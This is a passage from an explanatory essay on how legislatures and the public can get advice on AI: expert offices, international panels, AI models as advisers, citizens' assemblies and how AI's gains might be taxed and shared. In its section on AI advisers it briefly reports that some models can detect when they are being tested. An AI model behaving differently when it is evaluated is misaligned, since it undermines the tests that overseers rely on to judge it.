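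Much of the suspicion came from the OTA's sceptical work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against ballistic missiles that President Reagan proposed in 1983. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Three reviewers chosen by the OTA's director stood by the study, though Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence. Congress kept giving the programme billions of dollars a year, though less than Reagan wanted, and nobody ever built the shield. Being right about the technology did not protect the OTA from the charge of bias. Board members from both parties might have shared the blame, but Heritage's complaint was mainly about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed.

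The OTA had more influence on the Clean Air Act. While Congress was debating changes to the law in the 1980s and 1990s, OTA staff wrote a report on air pollution and helped committees in both chambers model what different provisions would do. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University that wants Congress to hire more experts, says the office guided landmark legislation. The modelling could not settle how to divide the costs between coal-mining states and everyone else, so Congress still had to bargain over that.

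The Center also describes what can happen when legislators rely on an interested party. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual" border fence of sensors and cameras that Boeing built. There were signs of technical trouble by 2007, but apparently nobody raised them during congressional oversight, and Boeing testified that the technology was proven. The government cancelled the project in 2011. An office like the OTA might have caught the problem, although its missile defence work suggests that Congress might not have listened.

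Broader evidence that expertise helps is suggestive at best. The Brennan Center cites research in which bills that used the language of research were 82 per cent more likely than others to become law, but offices with better staff may both write better bills and cite more studies. Trust is a stronger reason for a legislature to have its own expert advisers. Congressional staff with the most pronounced political views trusted Congress's own support agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared those views.

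### What replaced it, and who pays the experts

The law that created the OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. Zach Graves, a policy analyst who has argued for bringing the office back, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost about $100 million a year.

Instead, Congress expanded a technology team at the GAO. It grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023, according to the Brennan Center, and produced 46 assessments and short explainers in roughly its first three years. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

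Private money fills part of the remaining gap. The Horizon Fellowship places technology experts in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff and takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say such programmes too often have ties to the technology industry, but some other funders have agendas too. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for Horizon fellows in offices that worked on AI policy.

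A fellow may be honest and still bring her funder's sense of which problems matter. A member who hears about extinction more often than about clerks' jobs will probably write a different bill from one who hears the reverse. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself. One obstacle is that AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. For this reason, Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, from the usual civil service pay limits.

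Germany and Britain have kept their parliamentary offices. The German parliament's office dates from 1990, and researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract. The office published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch, whereas a typical OTA report took much longer. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with charitable funding and later became a permanent part of Parliament. It is best known for briefings of about four pages. Doctoral students, many with public research funding, also work there for a few months at a time, so fellowships need not depend on industry. A short briefing suits an MP who has an hour to prepare, but it cannot include the kind of modelling that the OTA did on air pollution.

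### International panels

Three international bodies of experts now advise governments on AI.

| Body | Who sits on it | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 people whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Preliminary report in July 2026; a fuller one due in 2027 |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers whom some 30 countries and several international bodies nominated | Summarise the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
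| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 experts, independent of AI companies, whom the European Commission selects | Help the Commission enforce the AI Act on general-purpose models | Advice, and formal alerts about dangerous models |

The UN chose its panel from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality, and all must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The panel may not prescribe policy, and neither it nor the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the forum it reports to, can make rules. The appointments still became political when the United States insisted on a recorded vote, according to New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts to Guide Governance*.

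Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). This makes the report hard to dismiss as one faction's view, but less useful to a legislator whose witnesses disagree, because contested claims are the most likely to be left out. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for good evidence may get it too late to act on it. Requiring broad consensus makes that wait longer.

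Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Dozens of other people worked on the report and on the UN panel, but by Goldman's test, agreement between the two is still weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

The UN report also shows how hard it is to keep values out of expert advice. Its summary contrasts losing work to AI with gaining "good jobs", which it defines by fair pay, autonomy and a path to social dignity. Many people would accept that definition, but some hope AI will free everyone from jobs, and no study could show that their ideal is wrong. In Pielke's terms this is hardly stealth advocacy, since anyone can read the definition and dispute it. Ethics commissions, which governments appoint to advise on moral questions, state openly that values are their subject.

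The UN panel will probably matter most to smaller countries. Reuters reported its finding that most governments, including those of some rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the newest models themselves (The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). A legislator in Nairobi also cannot summon Anthropic's scientists as easily as one in Washington can. The EU's panel has the most direct legal effect, because it can formally alert the Commission that a model may be dangerous, and the Commission can then open its own evaluation.

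### AI systems as advisers

Legislators already use chatbots to prepare for hearings and draft amendments. Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, asks whether language models could replace the human experts who advise an assembly of a few hundred representatives. The representatives would still debate and vote by themselves.

The Czech philosopher sees several advantages in consulting an AI model. Good experts are scarce, especially in poorer countries, and have little time, while a model answers at once and a member can keep questioning it until she understands. It can also combine law, economics and computer science, where a human expert usually knows one of them. It has no career to protect. And since each member could consult it privately, members might form more independent opinions than they do after attending the same hearing.

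Špecián accepts that models sometimes invent facts but worries more about values. Developers train a model to be helpful and harmless, and they decide what it should do when those aims conflict. If a whole parliament relied on that model, the developers' choices, which nobody voted for, would influence its laws. Špecián's remedies include training models specifically to advise legislators, under rules that a democratic body has approved. Several models could also answer the same question or argue against each other, supplying dissenting opinions as well as a majority view.

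He expects debate to catch some errors and voting to cancel out most of the rest. But errors cancel only if they are fairly independent, and members who all consult the same model would be like Y in Goldman's example, who repeats whatever X thinks.

A model is also hard to judge by Goldman's other checks. It produces fluent arguments whether or not they are correct, and the UN panel warns that people often mistake confident language for reliability. The frontier developer that built the model has interests, even if the model has none of its own.

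An AI model's track record looks more promising, because testers can ask a model thousands of questions, far more than any human witness has answered. But if the answers were already in its training data, a good score shows memory rather than foresight. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. And because new versions replace old ones every few months, a legislator may be consulting the record of a model she can no longer use.

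Models can now do original research, which they could not when Špecián wrote, but ability alone does not make an adviser easier to check. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, whereas no program can verify a forecast of how many clerks will lose their jobs by 2030.

Putting human analysts between the models and members of Congress would help. The GAO is already bringing AI into its work for Congress. Its analysts could put the same question to models from rival companies, trace the claims back to their sources and report where the models disagreed. Someone would still have to pick the models and word the questions, and a member who distrusted those choices would have to judge the analysts much as they would any other expert.

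## Citizens' assemblies and what they have said about AI

Experts have no special standing to say how much delay to new drugs a country should accept for the sake of safer AI, and many people asked by a pollster would be thinking about the question for the first time. A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot, a method called sortition, and gives them time to think before they answer.

Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot. Modern citizens' assemblies, whose members are also chosen by lot, have spread since the 1980s. *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, by DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, cites an OECD count of 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023. Few of them dealt with AI.

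### From a letter to a vote

In November 2025 the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it worked.

Organisers first have to decide what to ask. "How should the country help workers adapt to AI?" presupposes that AI will replace some of them, unlike "How fast may firms replace workers with AI?" EPFL asked broadly for people's concerns, expectations and proposals. A question that broad lets members choose their own priorities but leaves little time for each.

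EPFL wrote to 7,000 addresses supplied by the Federal Statistical Office, asking recipients to fill in a questionnaire about AI and say whether they could attend for four days. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and free to come. EPFL then drew 40 members in a weighted lottery, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would come close to its targets for age, sex, education and political views.

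On the first day the members talked in small groups about how they used AI, and agreed on rules such as equal speaking time. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, explained how AI works and the data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament, one from the Centre party and one Green, discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. The second day began with a "power walk", an exercise meant to show members that some people find it easier to speak up than others. Members then heard and questioned experts, worked in groups on the issues they cared about, and voted on their preferences, which left eight clusters of issues.

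On the third day they reduced the eight to five, partly by merging them, and five groups each set objectives for one. On the last day they drafted proposals, which the whole assembly debated. They voted where they had to choose, and corrected the wording together on a large screen. They did all this without using AI. With forty people in five groups, about eight people set the objectives on jobs in part of a day. That is more thought than most voters can give the subject, but much less than a parliamentary committee would give a bill.

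### Who volunteers

Suppose organisers send 20,000 letters in a country where 40 per cent of adults are graduates. About 8,000 letters go to graduates and 12,000 to everyone else. If 6 per cent of the graduates and 2 per cent of the others volunteer, the organisers have 480 graduates and 240 non-graduates to choose from. An ordinary lottery among these 720 people would select about 67 graduates for an assembly of 100.

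Organisers therefore draw 40 members from the graduates and 60 from the others, which is known as stratified selection. A graduate who volunteers has a 1 in 12 chance of a seat, and a non-graduate has a 1 in 4 chance. The chance for the average person who received a letter is the same in both groups:

$$0.06\times\frac{40}{480}=0.02\times\frac{60}{240}=0.005$$

The lottery has restored the 40/60 balance, but it can only choose from people who volunteered. Suppose 4,000 of the 12,000 non-graduates have given up on politics and only 1 per cent of them volunteer, while 2.5 per cent of the other 8,000 do. That again gives 240 volunteers, 40 of whom have given up on politics. This group makes up a third of the country's non-graduates but a sixth of the non-graduate volunteers, so it would get about 10 of the 60 seats instead of 20. The assembly would match the census on education, and its organisers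 might never notice the gap. They could also ask volunteers how much they trust politics and set a quota for that, but volunteers would still differ from other people in some way that nobody had thought to ask about.

EPFL published enough figures to show part of this happening. The percentages for political position leave out people who did not give one.

| Per cent of each group | 734 who answered the questionnaire | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
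|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0 | 49.2 | 37.5 |
| Placed themselves at 8 to 10 on a left-right scale of 0 to 10 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3 | 26.6 | 22.5 |

The lottery overcorrected for the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected the shortage of right-wingers, who ended up with three of the 40 places. The 734 were only about a tenth of the people EPFL had written to, and EPFL thinks the technical subject may have put off people who felt they knew little about AI. Very few of the 40 were unemployed and most came from households with enough money, which is a weakness in a group discussing what society owes people who lose their jobs.

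People also drop out between the lottery and the first meeting. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, found that across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, racial minorities, indigenous people, people in less permanent housing and the least educated dropped out more often. If an assembly of 100 had 40 graduates, and one in twenty graduates and one in five non-graduates dropped out, graduates would make up 44 per cent of those left. Organisers often keep reserves for this reason. Assos and colleagues wrote an algorithm that uses past assemblies to estimate how likely each member is to drop out, then picks the reserves who would best fill the likely gaps. On data from real assemblies, it kept the balance better than the usual methods and needed fewer reserves.

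### Whether deliberation changes minds

The political scientist James Fishkin, who runs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll to measure how deliberation affects people's opinions. A random sample answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small moderated groups, questions experts, and then answers the same questions again. Participants don't have to agree on anything or write recommendations. A control group answers both questionnaires but doesn't deliberate.

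The control group matters because opinions also change for reasons other than deliberation. Suppose support for a levy on AI companies rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants, but a wave of redundancies in the same weeks raises it from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group. The effect of deliberating is then (62 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 8 percentage points, not 12.

Deliberation can change opinions a lot. In Fishkin's first British poll, in 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime. The share who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent, and participants answered factual questions better than before. In *America in One Room*, a 2019 experiment, 523 American voters deliberated for a long weekend while 844 others served as a control group. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented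 immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Republicans and Democrats also rated each other about 13 points more warmly afterwards on a 100-point scale.

It is less clear how long such changes last once people return to their usual friends and news. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin followed up with participants in a larger deliberation one year later, at the American midterm elections, to see whether their considered views had influenced their votes.

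A control group can show that deliberating changed opinions, but not that it improved them. One-sided briefing material would change opinions too, perhaps by more. The average change can also hide how individual members moved. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) distinguish deliberation that reshuffles who agrees with whom from deliberation that moves everyone in parallel. If a clerk who rated a levy 8 out of 10 and a software firm's owner who rated it 2 finish at 9 and 3, they are still six points apart and on the same sides. If they finish at 5 and 6, each has probably been persuaded by some of the other's arguments.

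Stanford has run several deliberative polls on AI. Meta sponsored an early one on AI chatbots, with more than 1,500 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum*, 2024). Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on the proposals in a Colorado law, which covers software that makes decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Comparing final answers between groups this small would detect only large effects, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to nine points between the national groups and about 18 points between the Colorado ones. Comparing each person's answers before and after the deliberation gives a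 more precise estimate.

A month later, according to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online about AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in the initiative. Both polls asked how companies should build and use AI products, not whether anyone should build superintelligence or who should own it.

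### What forty people in Switzerland proposed

The Swiss members' 20 proposals cover more than those polls did. The members wanted dignity and financial support for people whose work AI takes away or changes. They asked for retraining, a rethink of unemployment insurance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted umbrella organisations and professional unions to spend some of their funds on retraining.

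The levy would be difficult to administer, because somebody would have to decide which losses AI had caused. For example, Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), the record of Ireland's lower house, show that in June the deputy Eoin Hayes said Covalen, a firm that works for Meta, had made 720 people redundant and blamed AI for 540 of the redundancies. The Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, wondered whether some companies were really cutting jobs to pay for their investments in AI. Under the Swiss levy, a company in Covalen's position would have a reason to stop mentioning AI. The members identified who should pay but did not have time to work out how to prove that AI had caused a loss.

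They said less about ownership. They asked for lasting public funding for AI research, including Apertus, an open language model that Swiss public institutions built. They also asked that authors have the right to refuse to let AI use their work. They did not propose that the public own part of any AI company or receive a share of its profits.

To control AI, they wanted a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a task force against cybercrime. In their preamble, they summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master", called for limits on how far AI systems can decide for themselves, and said AI was perhaps developing too fast for politics. None of their proposals would limit the speed of development or the capabilities of future models, even though 63 per cent of the people who answered EPFL's questionnaire were very worried that AI might become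 too powerful or uncontrollable.

Several things may explain the omission. Switzerland has no frontier developer of its own, so its government has little control over the pace of AI development. EPFL's list of topics for the expert sessions includes open models, data security and regulation, but not the loss of control over advanced systems. When EPFL's questionnaire asked for priorities in AI policy, people chose protecting personal data far more often than preventing dangerous AI, so members may have worried more about other things.

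The assembly's most distinctive views concerned the place of AI in life. Members did not want an "all-AI" world and thought everyone should be free not to use AI. They proposed more money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, and a label to certify works made by people. They urged people to keep human friends and not to treat AI as human. But they assumed that displaced workers would move into other jobs, and did not consider what people should do, or live on, if there were too few jobs.

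### Assemblies elsewhere, and an Irish request

Belgium held a national panel in 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU ministers. Sixty residents drawn by lot met over three weekends to say what they wanted from European policy on AI. Hannaert (2026) reports in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that about 65 Brussels residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on responsible digital technology. This was the city's fourth climate assembly, so its subject was wider than AI and closer to energy and raw materials than to jobs.

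Some events with similar names choose their members differently. The "stakeholder assembly" described in University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* brought together 99 people for one day in spring 2026. They came from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups, as well as the wider public. They heard experts and deliberated, but the organisers did not choose them by lot to mirror the population, so their conclusions are better evidence of what informed insiders can agree on than of what the public would think. Their recommendations included a standing citizens' assembly on AI and a law requiring companies that use Scottish health data to show a public benefit.

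Ireland has considered a national citizens' assembly on AI but has not held one. Citizens' assemblies there preceded the referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion, so politicians know the method well. The Department of Enterprise's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* contains recommendations that young people had already sent to a minister. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee on AI, which had held hearings since June according to the broadcaster RTÉ, made 85 recommendations. One was to hold a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, which would give the public a say on "AI policy and ethics", according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The Dáil debated the committee's report in February (Dáil Éireann, 2026).

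The committee repeated the request in its second report on 9 June. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI would affect every sector, and cited an IMF estimate that it could affect up to 40 per cent of Irish jobs. He said that earlier assemblies had helped to build consensus and momentum. A week later nine deputies, with about 30 seconds each, questioned Martin about the government's AI strategy. Five brought up social media. Martin had proposed a forum of government, unions and employers on AI in the workplace. Neither he nor any of the deputies mentioned the assembly.

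In October, Martin planned a cabinet committee on AI (The Irish Times, *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact*, 2026). The next day he announced a new forum on AI's workplace effects (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). On 3 November Geoghegan was still proposing a citizens' assembly (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses*, 2026). Martin had told Dáil Éireann (2025) that both houses of parliament set up such assemblies by passing resolutions. The government, which includes Geoghegan's party, has a majority, so a lack of votes can't be the obstacle. A forum of unions and employers also does a different job from an assembly, since its members represent organisations with interests to defend and will probably bargain as much as they deliberate.

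### Who chooses the question and the experts

Critics of assemblies often object that the organisers decide the result by choosing the question, the experts and the briefing material. The Swiss assembly offers some support for this objection. EPFL organised it and partly paid for it, and an EPFL professor gave the introductory talk, which covered Swiss AI initiatives. The members then proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of who should get it.

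The members didn't feel steered, rating EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 in the exit survey. They may have arrived with this view, since universities were easily the most trusted institutions in EPFL's questionnaire, with 57 per cent expressing high trust in them, against 10 per cent for technology companies. But members can judge only the experts they meet. If nobody argues that the money would do more good retraining clerks, they are unlikely to notice that the argument is missing. On average, members also finished with a more favourable view of AI. Without a control group, it is impossible to say whether that came from learning about AI, the choice of speakers, or something else that happened that month.

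Organisers can reduce the problem by publishing the briefing material in advance, letting members call their own witnesses, and giving opponents a part in choosing the speakers. In the Brussels assembly, an observatory of outside experts monitors the content and process. EPFL could easily have taken these measures. Parliaments are open to influence too, since someone picks the witnesses for their committees and legislators meet many more lobbyists than assembly members do. But if a government picks an assembly's question, and the point of the assembly is to get an answer that parliament could not give, the government can't dismiss the organisers' influence on the ground that parliament is no better.

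### Speaking for people who were not there

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that an assembly can be fair and well informed, and still denies that it can decide for everyone else. Her argument, from *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), goes roughly like this:

1. An assembly represents the people because the lottery makes its members resemble them.
2. Its conclusions deserve attention because its members have learned about the question and deliberated.
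3. Learning and deliberating change what members think, so they no longer think as the people do.
4. If the law followed their conclusions for that reason, everyone else would have to defer to opinions that they do not share and have not had the chance to examine.
5. People who must defer blindly are not governing themselves.

The evidence for deliberative polls makes the third premise hard to deny. The more an assembly changes its members' minds, the better it supports Lafont's argument. Someone in Lausanne who distrusts AI learns little about her own reasons by hearing that 40 of her neighbours liked AI more after four days at EPFL.

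Fishkin usually answers that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had the time and information. This makes the poll useful as advice, but it describes a hypothetical public, and the volunteers who take part differ from the real public in ways that a lottery cannot remove. DemocracyNext points out that AI affects everyone but nobody can take part in every decision, so a lottery shares the responsibility. Citizens already defer to parliaments and juries without hearing all their reasons. Lafont can reply that voters can dismiss a parliament and change the law that a jury applies.

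Many people say they would accept the arrangement. A 2020 Pew survey that DemocracyNext cites found that on average 77 per cent of people in France, Britain, the United States and Germany thought it important for governments to create assemblies that make recommendations on national laws. In another survey, 55 to 71 per cent in four European countries wanted governments to be obliged to carry out the recommendations. These figures measure perceived legitimacy, so they don't answer Lafont's objection, which is about the right to decide. They do show that people would often willingly defer in the way she objects to.

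Lafont would still use assemblies, mainly to start arguments in the wider public. For example, if the Swiss members' levy surprised people, newspapers and parties would have reason to ask what had persuaded the members, and everyone else could accept or reject the levy after hearing the answer. On this view, an assembly's reasons are its most important output. The EPFL report gives the proposals in full but little of the arguments for and against each one, so readers who disagree have little to engage with.

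Her objection has much less force against advice that parliament is free to reject. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a more ambitious global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI, independent of both the companies and national governments. That independence would protect the assembly from the people with the most to gain, but it would also make it harder for the billions of people who were not members to reject its conclusions by voting.

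### Parties, unions and movements

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on deliberation and on choosing participants by lottery. They say that most people enter politics as members of groups and because they care about a cause, rather than as disinterested individuals working out the best policy from first principles. Parties, unions and movements last, so their members learn to bargain and to keep taking part after they lose. Members of an assembly disperse after a few weekends and don't have to keep promises to one another.

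Their example is the algorithm that allocates kidneys for transplant in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness, won a place in it. Agreeing on an algorithm took ten years. Few were fully satisfied with the result, but most could accept it because the groups had dealt with one another for so long. Farrell and Han also point to ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and others in Minnesota, which helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a majority of one in the state senate. An assembly could have recommended the same package but could not have held that majority together.

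The Swiss proposals on jobs have this weakness. The members wanted to spend some of the unions' and umbrella organisations' money on retraining, but those organisations had no seats. A union would have known how much money there was and what its members would give up for retraining. Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement this kind of politics, and they say they have exaggerated the contrast to make it clearer. They therefore object to relying on assemblies, and few supporters of assemblies would abolish parties or unions.

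Organised groups leave people out too. The kidney patients knew they were patients, but many of the people AI will affect most don't yet know it, so they can hardly form a movement. Ten years is also a long time to negotiate over a technology that changes every few months. The Irish forum will include unions and employers, but a school-leaver who never gets her first office job because a company used AI instead would belong to neither. An assembly might well include someone like her if she replied to the invitation letter.

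## Deciding how the gains and losses from AI are shared

A school-leaver who never gets her first office job loses a wage. She also loses bargaining power, because an employer who can do without her has no reason to improve an offer. A monthly government payment would replace the wage but would not restore her bargaining power.

Societies also have to decide how to divide ownership, access and risk. People who own shares in AI companies receive income and can vote on what the companies do. Access to AI matters to a clerk who wants to start a business with AI agents as her staff. Somebody has to bear the risks, from accidents to a crash in the value of AI companies. In a panel discussion transcribed in The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created*, Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, doubted that sharing income would be enough. In her view,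 a basic income (a regular payment to everyone with no conditions) would make people dependent on companies that might have little reason to keep paying for it. She would share skills, capital and ownership before most of the gains arrive.

### What workers receive now

American workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This labour share is the lowest since the series began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that it was 63.9 per cent in early 2000. The Bureau first put the spring 2026 figure at 52.8 per cent, but has since revised it upwards.

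Another measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, the total income generated by the whole economy. The share was 49.6 per cent in the same quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports that the share was 58 per cent in 1980. In an economy of a little over $31 trillion, that 8.4-point fall equals about $2.6 trillion a year, or more than $7,000 per American.

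AI probably explains little of this so far. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent gap between profits and pay largely to older automation and cost-cutting. Wages can also rise while the share falls. Average hourly pay rose 1 per cent faster than prices over the year to the third quarter.

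Transformative AI could push workers' share of income much lower, and the money would go to owners of capital, whose holdings are far more unequal than wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies.

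### Why a vote does not settle a division

Suppose a parliament has raised $90 billion from AI companies and must divide it among office workers, manual workers and pensioners. The three groups have equal numbers of votes, and each votes for whichever division gives it more.

| Proposal | Office workers | Manual workers | Pensioners | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 45 | 0 | B, which office workers and pensioners prefer |
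| B | 60 | 0 | 30 | C, which manual workers and pensioners prefer |
| C | 0 | 40 | 50 | A, which office and manual workers prefer |

The votes form a cycle. An equal split of 30 each doesn't end the cycle, because it loses to proposal A. Every division loses to some other one, because at least one bloc gets something, and the other two can outvote it and divide its share between them.

The result therefore depends on who sets the order of voting. If a committee chair holds a vote between two of these proposals and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A chair who favours pensioners would put C last.

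Real parliaments pass budgets because parties discipline their members, rules limit amendments, and a bloc that betrays its partners today may need them next year. These constraints make the outcome more stable, but they also make it depend as much on procedure and old alliances as on what a majority wants.

### Whether deliberation makes preferences more orderly

Circles can also appear when people disagree about policy and not only about their own shares. For example, three legislators might be choosing between no levy on AI companies, a small one and a large one. Ann ranks them none, small, large. Ben ranks them small, large, none. Carla wants a large levy but thinks a small one would combine the drawbacks of the other two options, so she ranks them large, none, small. By two votes to one, no levy beats a small one, a small one beats a large one, and a large one beats no levy.

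Now suppose Carla hears the others out and decides that a small levy would at least be a start. Her favourite is still the large levy, but having no levy is now her last choice. The small levy then beats both alternatives, even though nobody has changed their favourite.

After this change the three rankings are "single-peaked", meaning the options can be put in one order, here from none to large, so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting then has a stable winner, the favourite of the voter in the middle.

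In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean looked for this effect in deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of each group whose rankings fitted a single common order, and this share tended to be larger after deliberation than before. Participants did not in general come to agree more about what to do, so the gain came from a shared understanding of what they disagreed about.

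The effect was stronger on subjects that had received little public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. A tax on AI companies is already in Senate bills and campaign speeches, so deliberation will probably have less effect there. The common order may also come from the organisers. If the briefing material lists three sizes of levy, participants will probably think in terms of size, and someone who would rather own shares in the companies won't find that option on the list. Good reasoning also can't remove the circle in the $90 billion example as long as each bloc cares only about its own share. Deliberation can help there if it persuades people to argue about a general rule instead, such as one tax rate for everybody with equal payments in return.

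### The tax a majority would choose

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard worked out what a majority would want under such a rule, in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). A simplified version is enough to show how it works. Everyone pays the same rate t on their income y, and the state pays the proceeds back in equal amounts. Taxing also wastes money, because people work less, invest less or hide income, and the waste grows with the square of the rate. If ȳ is the mean income, a person ends up with

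$$c(t)=(1-t)\,y+\left(t-\frac{t^{2}}{2}\right)\bar{y}$$

Raising the rate slightly costs her y in tax and brings her (1 − t)ȳ in payments. She wants it to rise until the two are equal, which gives

$$t=1-\frac{y}{\bar{y}}$$

Anyone with more than the mean income wants no tax, and below the mean, poorer people want higher rates. Each person likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, so preferences are single-peaked and majority voting selects the rate preferred by the person with the median income. That rate is 1 minus the ratio of median to mean income.

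With a median income of $50,000 and a mean of $70,000, the tax rate is 29 per cent, and the median voter ends up with about $52,900. Suppose AI then raises the mean to $200,000, mostly through profits, while the median falls to $40,000. The tax rate rises to 80 per cent, and the median voter ends up with $104,000, even though the tax destroys almost a third of all income.

The American record does not support the forecast that displaced workers can vote themselves more of the gains as those gains become more unequal. Between 1980 and 2026, while labour's share of income was falling, the top federal tax rate on personal income went from 70 to 37 per cent and the rate on corporate profits from 46 to 21.

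### Why governments tax less than that

The more easily capital can leave a country to escape a tax, the larger the waste in the formula. If the waste were four times as large at every tax rate, the majority's preferred rate would be a quarter as high, or 20 per cent in the second example. Growiec and colleagues expect that without cooperation between countries, AI companies would use tax havens and complicated internal transfers to avoid paying. As a partial remedy, they mention taxing companies according to their sales in a country, since customers are harder to move than data centres.

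The median voter also gets her rate only if somebody puts it to a vote. Suppose the present tax is 10 per cent and her favourite is 29. A committee that wants low taxes can propose nothing. A committee that wants high taxes could offer a choice between 10 and 47 per cent, and she would take the 47 because it is slightly closer to 29. In Congress, the safety bills need 60 votes in the Senate, but Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a simple majority can pass tax bills through a process called budget reconciliation. Democrats could therefore pass an AI tax in the new Congress without any Republican votes, though not over a presidential veto.

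Richer people may also have more influence over policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes in American policy with surveys of what people wanted. After allowing for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, they found that the average citizen's views had almost no independent influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the data and found that middle-income and rich people had agreed on about nine proposals in ten. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. That is a modest advantage, but a tax on capital is the sort of proposal on which the two groups might disagree.

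Finally, some people who would benefit from a tax don't want it. They may think the payments are undeserved, or fear what would happen to people who no longer had to work.

### The "intelligence curse"

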